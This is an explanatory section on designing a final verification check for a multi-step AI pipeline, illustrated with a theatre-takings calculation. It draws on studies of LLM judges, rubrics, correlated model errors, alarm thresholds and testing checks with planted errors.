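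## Designing a top-level check for an AI pipeline

Suppose a theatre manager asks an AI pipeline for the takings from eight performances, after refunds. One AI call looks up the number of tickets sold, another multiplies it by the price, another subtracts the refunds, and the last writes the reply. The manager wants to add a final call that decides whether the reply could be right. Evidence from human experts suggests how to design this check. Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these suggestions on AI models, and not all of the results support them.

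### Write down what to expect

The checker should write down what a correct answer would look like before it sees the pipeline's answer. For the theatre, it could note that eight full houses would bring in 182,000 dollars and that refunds can only lower the total. A checker that sees the answer first may adjust its estimate to match. The catapult engineers mostly found the swapped masses when they had a firm expectation.

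*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt that does something similar. A model reads only the request, works out what form the answer should take, sketches what a strong answer must cover and lists the most likely mistakes. It then writes a *rubric* (a list of criteria) made up of four to seven questions that a judge can check one at a time.

Models are not very good at writing rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), models judged pairs of answers consistently worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and extra computing time did not close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55 between scores based on AI-written and human-written rubrics. The correlation was highest when the model could first look up rubrics for similar requests. If a pipeline handles the same kind of request every day, it is probably worth having a person write the rubric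 once.

These experiments did not compare expectations written before seeing an answer with those written after, so the advice about order is inferred from human experts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives it some indirect support, reporting that seeing earlier scores makes an AI judge less independent.

### Show the request and the answer, but not the reasoning

The checker needs the manager's original words. If an earlier call shortened the request to "calculate the takings" and the checker receives only that version, it can't detect that the pipeline left out the refunds.

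The check hides the intermediate reasoning because a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer look right. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how the model o4-mini explained its verdicts on reasoning that researchers had altered. When it wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to say the step "directly follows", which suggests it was judging plausibility instead of checking the logic.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a new conversation than in the one that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. Reviews in a new conversation, which contained only the finished text, scored 28.6%. In the original conversation, a single review scored 27.1%, which is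 not significantly worse, and a second review scored 21.7%. The experiment is good evidence against asking for a second review in the same conversation, but only weak evidence that seeing the earlier work spoils a first review.

A later experiment by the same author seems to contradict the advice to show the request. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same texts to models from other developers, with and without the original request. Leaving it out raised the F1 of two weaker models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and made almost no difference to the strongest. Song did not test whether these differences were significant, and the planted errors did not include answers to the wrong question, which are the main reason for showing the request.

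Hiding the reasoning can also make a check miss errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which an AI judge that read the request, the record of the work and the output agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for simpler judges. *trajectory-judge* (2026) studies faults in an agent's work that leave its final reply unchanged, so nobody could detect them from the reply alone.

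Not every model benefits from reading the work, however. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether a judge model's score for the work adds information once the outcome and cost are known. A larger model's scores did, but those from four small models added nothing detectable.

A pipeline can avoid this choice by using both a stepwise checker that reads everything and a top-level checker that sees only the request and the reply. If the request is for a proof, the top-level checker has to see the proof, since that is the reply, but it doesn't have to follow every line. It can check what the proof assumes and what else the method would prove.

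### Ask specific questions

For a calculation, the checker should test whether the size and units are right and whether the answer behaves correctly in limiting cases. For example, if nobody had asked for a refund, the theatre's takings should equal the number of tickets times the price. For a proof, it should check whether the argument uses every hypothesis and whether the same method would prove something false. For any reply, it should check whether the reply answers the question the person asked.

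Specific instructions help AI models find errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two models to verify a manuscript instead of reviewing it raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on reasoning with missing steps. A general prompt found 31% of the omissions, while a prompt that listed types of error found 79%. Both prompts had a 20% false-alarm rate. The choice of prompt made little difference to how well models found contradictions and invented facts.

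The largest gains come from rubrics written for a particular problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 AI-written competition proofs from 0 to 7, then asked models to score the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3.

| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Scores within one point of the experts' | Average difference from the experts' score |
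|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme and reference solution | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Marking scheme only | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Reference solution only | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Neither | 49.5% | +0.92 |

Without a marking scheme or a solution, o3 marked bad proofs much too high. But the comparison favours the marking scheme, because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, its marks matched the experts' less closely.

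A pipeline working on a new problem has no reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts' grades agreed at 0.76, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. No model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme, or reached 0.70 with them. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow it. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grader without a solution could first outline the expected proof, but they did not test this.

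### When a list of claims is worse than an overall judgment

Checking each claim in an answer can miss what the answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares ways of judging an answer against a reference answer. In a test based on ambiguous questions, half of the answers covered only half of the reference. GPT-4.1 judged 56.5% of the answers correctly when it listed each answer's claims and checked them against the reference. It judged 72.0% correctly with an overall rubric that mentioned completeness, and 93.3% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each one in the answer.

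Listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as the overall rubric when the wrong answers were common misconceptions, which contain a false claim to find. The comparison also depends on how strictly omissions are judged. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and treated omissions more leniently, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than the overall rubric.

The final check should therefore break the request into parts and look for each one, such as the refunds, in the reply. This advice goes a little beyond the experiment, because a request doesn't contain the answer the way a reference does.

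Research on professional work also supports using specific criteria, with some exceptions. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to align AI grades with human ones. It also cites a study where pairwise comparisons recovered the lawyers' ranking better than rubric scores did. In *PRBench* (2025), most AI judges agreed with experts on specific, expert-written criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human feedback increased AI judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

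Yes-or-no questions seem best for deciding whether to stop an answer. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between AI judges and people was about 20 points higher with two options than with three, partly because two options leave less room to disagree. Scores are better for choosing among several answers. Ma and colleagues used o3 to pick the best of 16 proofs. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 out of 7 when it scored each one from 0 to 7, and 2.48 when it only marked each one correct or incorrect.

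### Use a different source of knowledge

A check is most useful when it doesn't share the pipeline's mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A stronger checker may therefore be less independent of the pipeline than a weaker one, even if it catches more errors overall.

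A different model can still help. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas two reviews by Claude found 64. If the two models' chances of finding an error had been independent, they would have found about 96. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared them with Korean descriptions and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

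Information from outside the models should be more independent. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes AI judges that retrieve documents or inspect files before reaching a verdict. The theatre's checker could look up the seat count and refund records itself instead of relying on numbers from earlier calls.

### Set the threshold from the costs

If letting a wrong answer through is 20 times as bad as investigating a correct one, the checker should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an error is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 3. More generally, an alarm is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong, times the harm of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is right, times the harm of a false alarm.

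AI checkers do not always set a sensible threshold for flagging errors by themselves. *FinVerBench* (2026) reports 14 runs in which models used a checklist to examine financial statements, some with planted errors and some without. In seven of the runs, the model flagged every statement as containing an error, so it caught all the planted errors but its verdicts were useless. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors in its sample and raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements.

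More specific questions can also raise too many false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a prompt that targeted omissions increased the share detected from 79% to 90%, but it also increased the false-alarm rate from 20% to 50%. Suppose 1,000 answers include 15 with omissions and 900 correct ones. The new prompt would catch one or two more omissions and raise 270 more false alarms, or about 160 for each additional omission.

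### Treat an alarm as a reason to search

When a check raises an alarm, the pipeline should search for the error step by step before producing a new answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested systems in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises it if it is rejected. When a model reviewed its own answers, it detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

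Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The first model changed three of these, making all three wrong. The false alarms did little harm mainly because the model left the other 15 unchanged. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that better error detection did not significantly improve final accuracy. It argues for judging a check by how many answers the resulting retries correct and how many they make wrong.

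The top-level checker should give its reason along with the alarm, so that the stepwise checker knows where to look first. If the reason is "this is more than a full theatre would pay", the stepwise checker should look at the tickets and the price. If the reason is that the reply answers the wrong question, the arithmetic may be fine, so the stepwise checker should first compare the manager's request with each call's version of it.

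If the search finds nothing, the answer may still be wrong, as Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was. The next step would be to calculate the answer by another method or ask a person, especially if missing an error would have serious consequences. These rules for handling an alarm are mostly inferred from how human experts work, since the AI experiments tested revision and retries, not a stepwise search.

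### Measure the check with planted errors

The only way to know how well the check works on a particular pipeline is to test it on a mix of correct answers and answers with known errors. A single catch rate is not enough, because it hides differences between types of error. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors when it saw the request, but only 21% of the missing functions in the same texts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a judge that detected 70% of cases on a criterion about brevity and 14% on one about verbosity.

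The test should also use replies as long as the real ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. The model found 50% of them in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist. The sample was small. A program can easily guard against invented errors by checking whether the passage that a checker complains about is in the reply.

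A tester can easily create a reply that answers the wrong question by keeping a correct reply and changing the request, for example from takings before refunds to takings after refunds. For other errors, it is probably better to change a number early in the pipeline and let the later calls use it, because an error planted in the final reply may be easier to detect than a real mistake.

Using an AI model to plant the errors saves time but may make the test too easy. When models graded Ospanov and colleagues' flawed proofs, they agreed with the correct grades somewhat better on the AI-made proofs than on the human-made ones. The test should therefore include real mistakes from the pipeline's past work.

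Small tests give only rough estimates of a check's catch rate and false-alarm rate. With 30 planted errors in a class and a true catch rate of 70%, the measured rate will usually be within about 16 percentage points of the truth. With 200 correct answers and a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually be within about 3 points.

### What the top-level check adds

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Sixty contain small slips, 25 contain gross errors, and 15 answer the wrong question. The following rates are assumed, not measured. The stepwise check catches 80% of both the slips and the gross errors, and 5% of the answers to the wrong question. The top-level check catches 10% of the slips, 90% of the gross errors, and 70% of the answers to the wrong question. The stepwise check wrongly flags 3% of correct answers, and the top-level check 5%. Suppose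 also that, within each class, an error that one check misses is no harder for the other to catch.

| Answers | Number | Stepwise check flags | Top-level check flags | At least one check flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small slips | 60 | 48 | 6 | 49.2 |
| Gross errors | 25 | 20 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Wrong question | 15 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| All wrong answers | 100 | 69 | 39 | 84 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 27 | 45 | 71 |

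The top-level check catches far fewer errors than the stepwise check, but adding it raises the total caught from 69 to 84. Ten of the 15 additional errors caught are answers to the wrong question. Adding the check also raises false alarms from 27 to 71, about three for each additional error caught. The check is therefore worth adding if a missed error does more harm than about three false alarms, ignoring the resources needed to run it.

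The result depends on the mix of errors. With 80 small slips, 15 gross errors and 5 answers to the wrong question, the top-level check would catch only about 8 more errors.

Now suppose that the top-level check shares some of the pipeline's mistakes. It might use the same model, misread the request in the same way or take a wrong number from an earlier call. Suppose it can't detect 60% of the errors in each class for this reason, and catches the rest at the same rates as before. (The 60% is also an assumption. Song cites research in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, but that is not quite the same quantity.)

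On its own, the top-level check would then catch about 16 errors instead of 39. The two checks together would catch 75 instead of 84, and they would catch only about 5 of the 15 answers to the wrong question. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, there would be about seven false alarms for each additional error caught.

Overlap between the two checks matters less. Suppose the top-level check keeps its original catch rate for each class of error but overlaps with the stepwise check as much as those rates allow. Together they would still catch 81 errors, because the stepwise check finds almost none of the answers to the wrong question. A designer with limited time should therefore make sure that the top-level check works from the original request and uses a separate source of facts, even if it sometimes repeats what the stepwise check has found.
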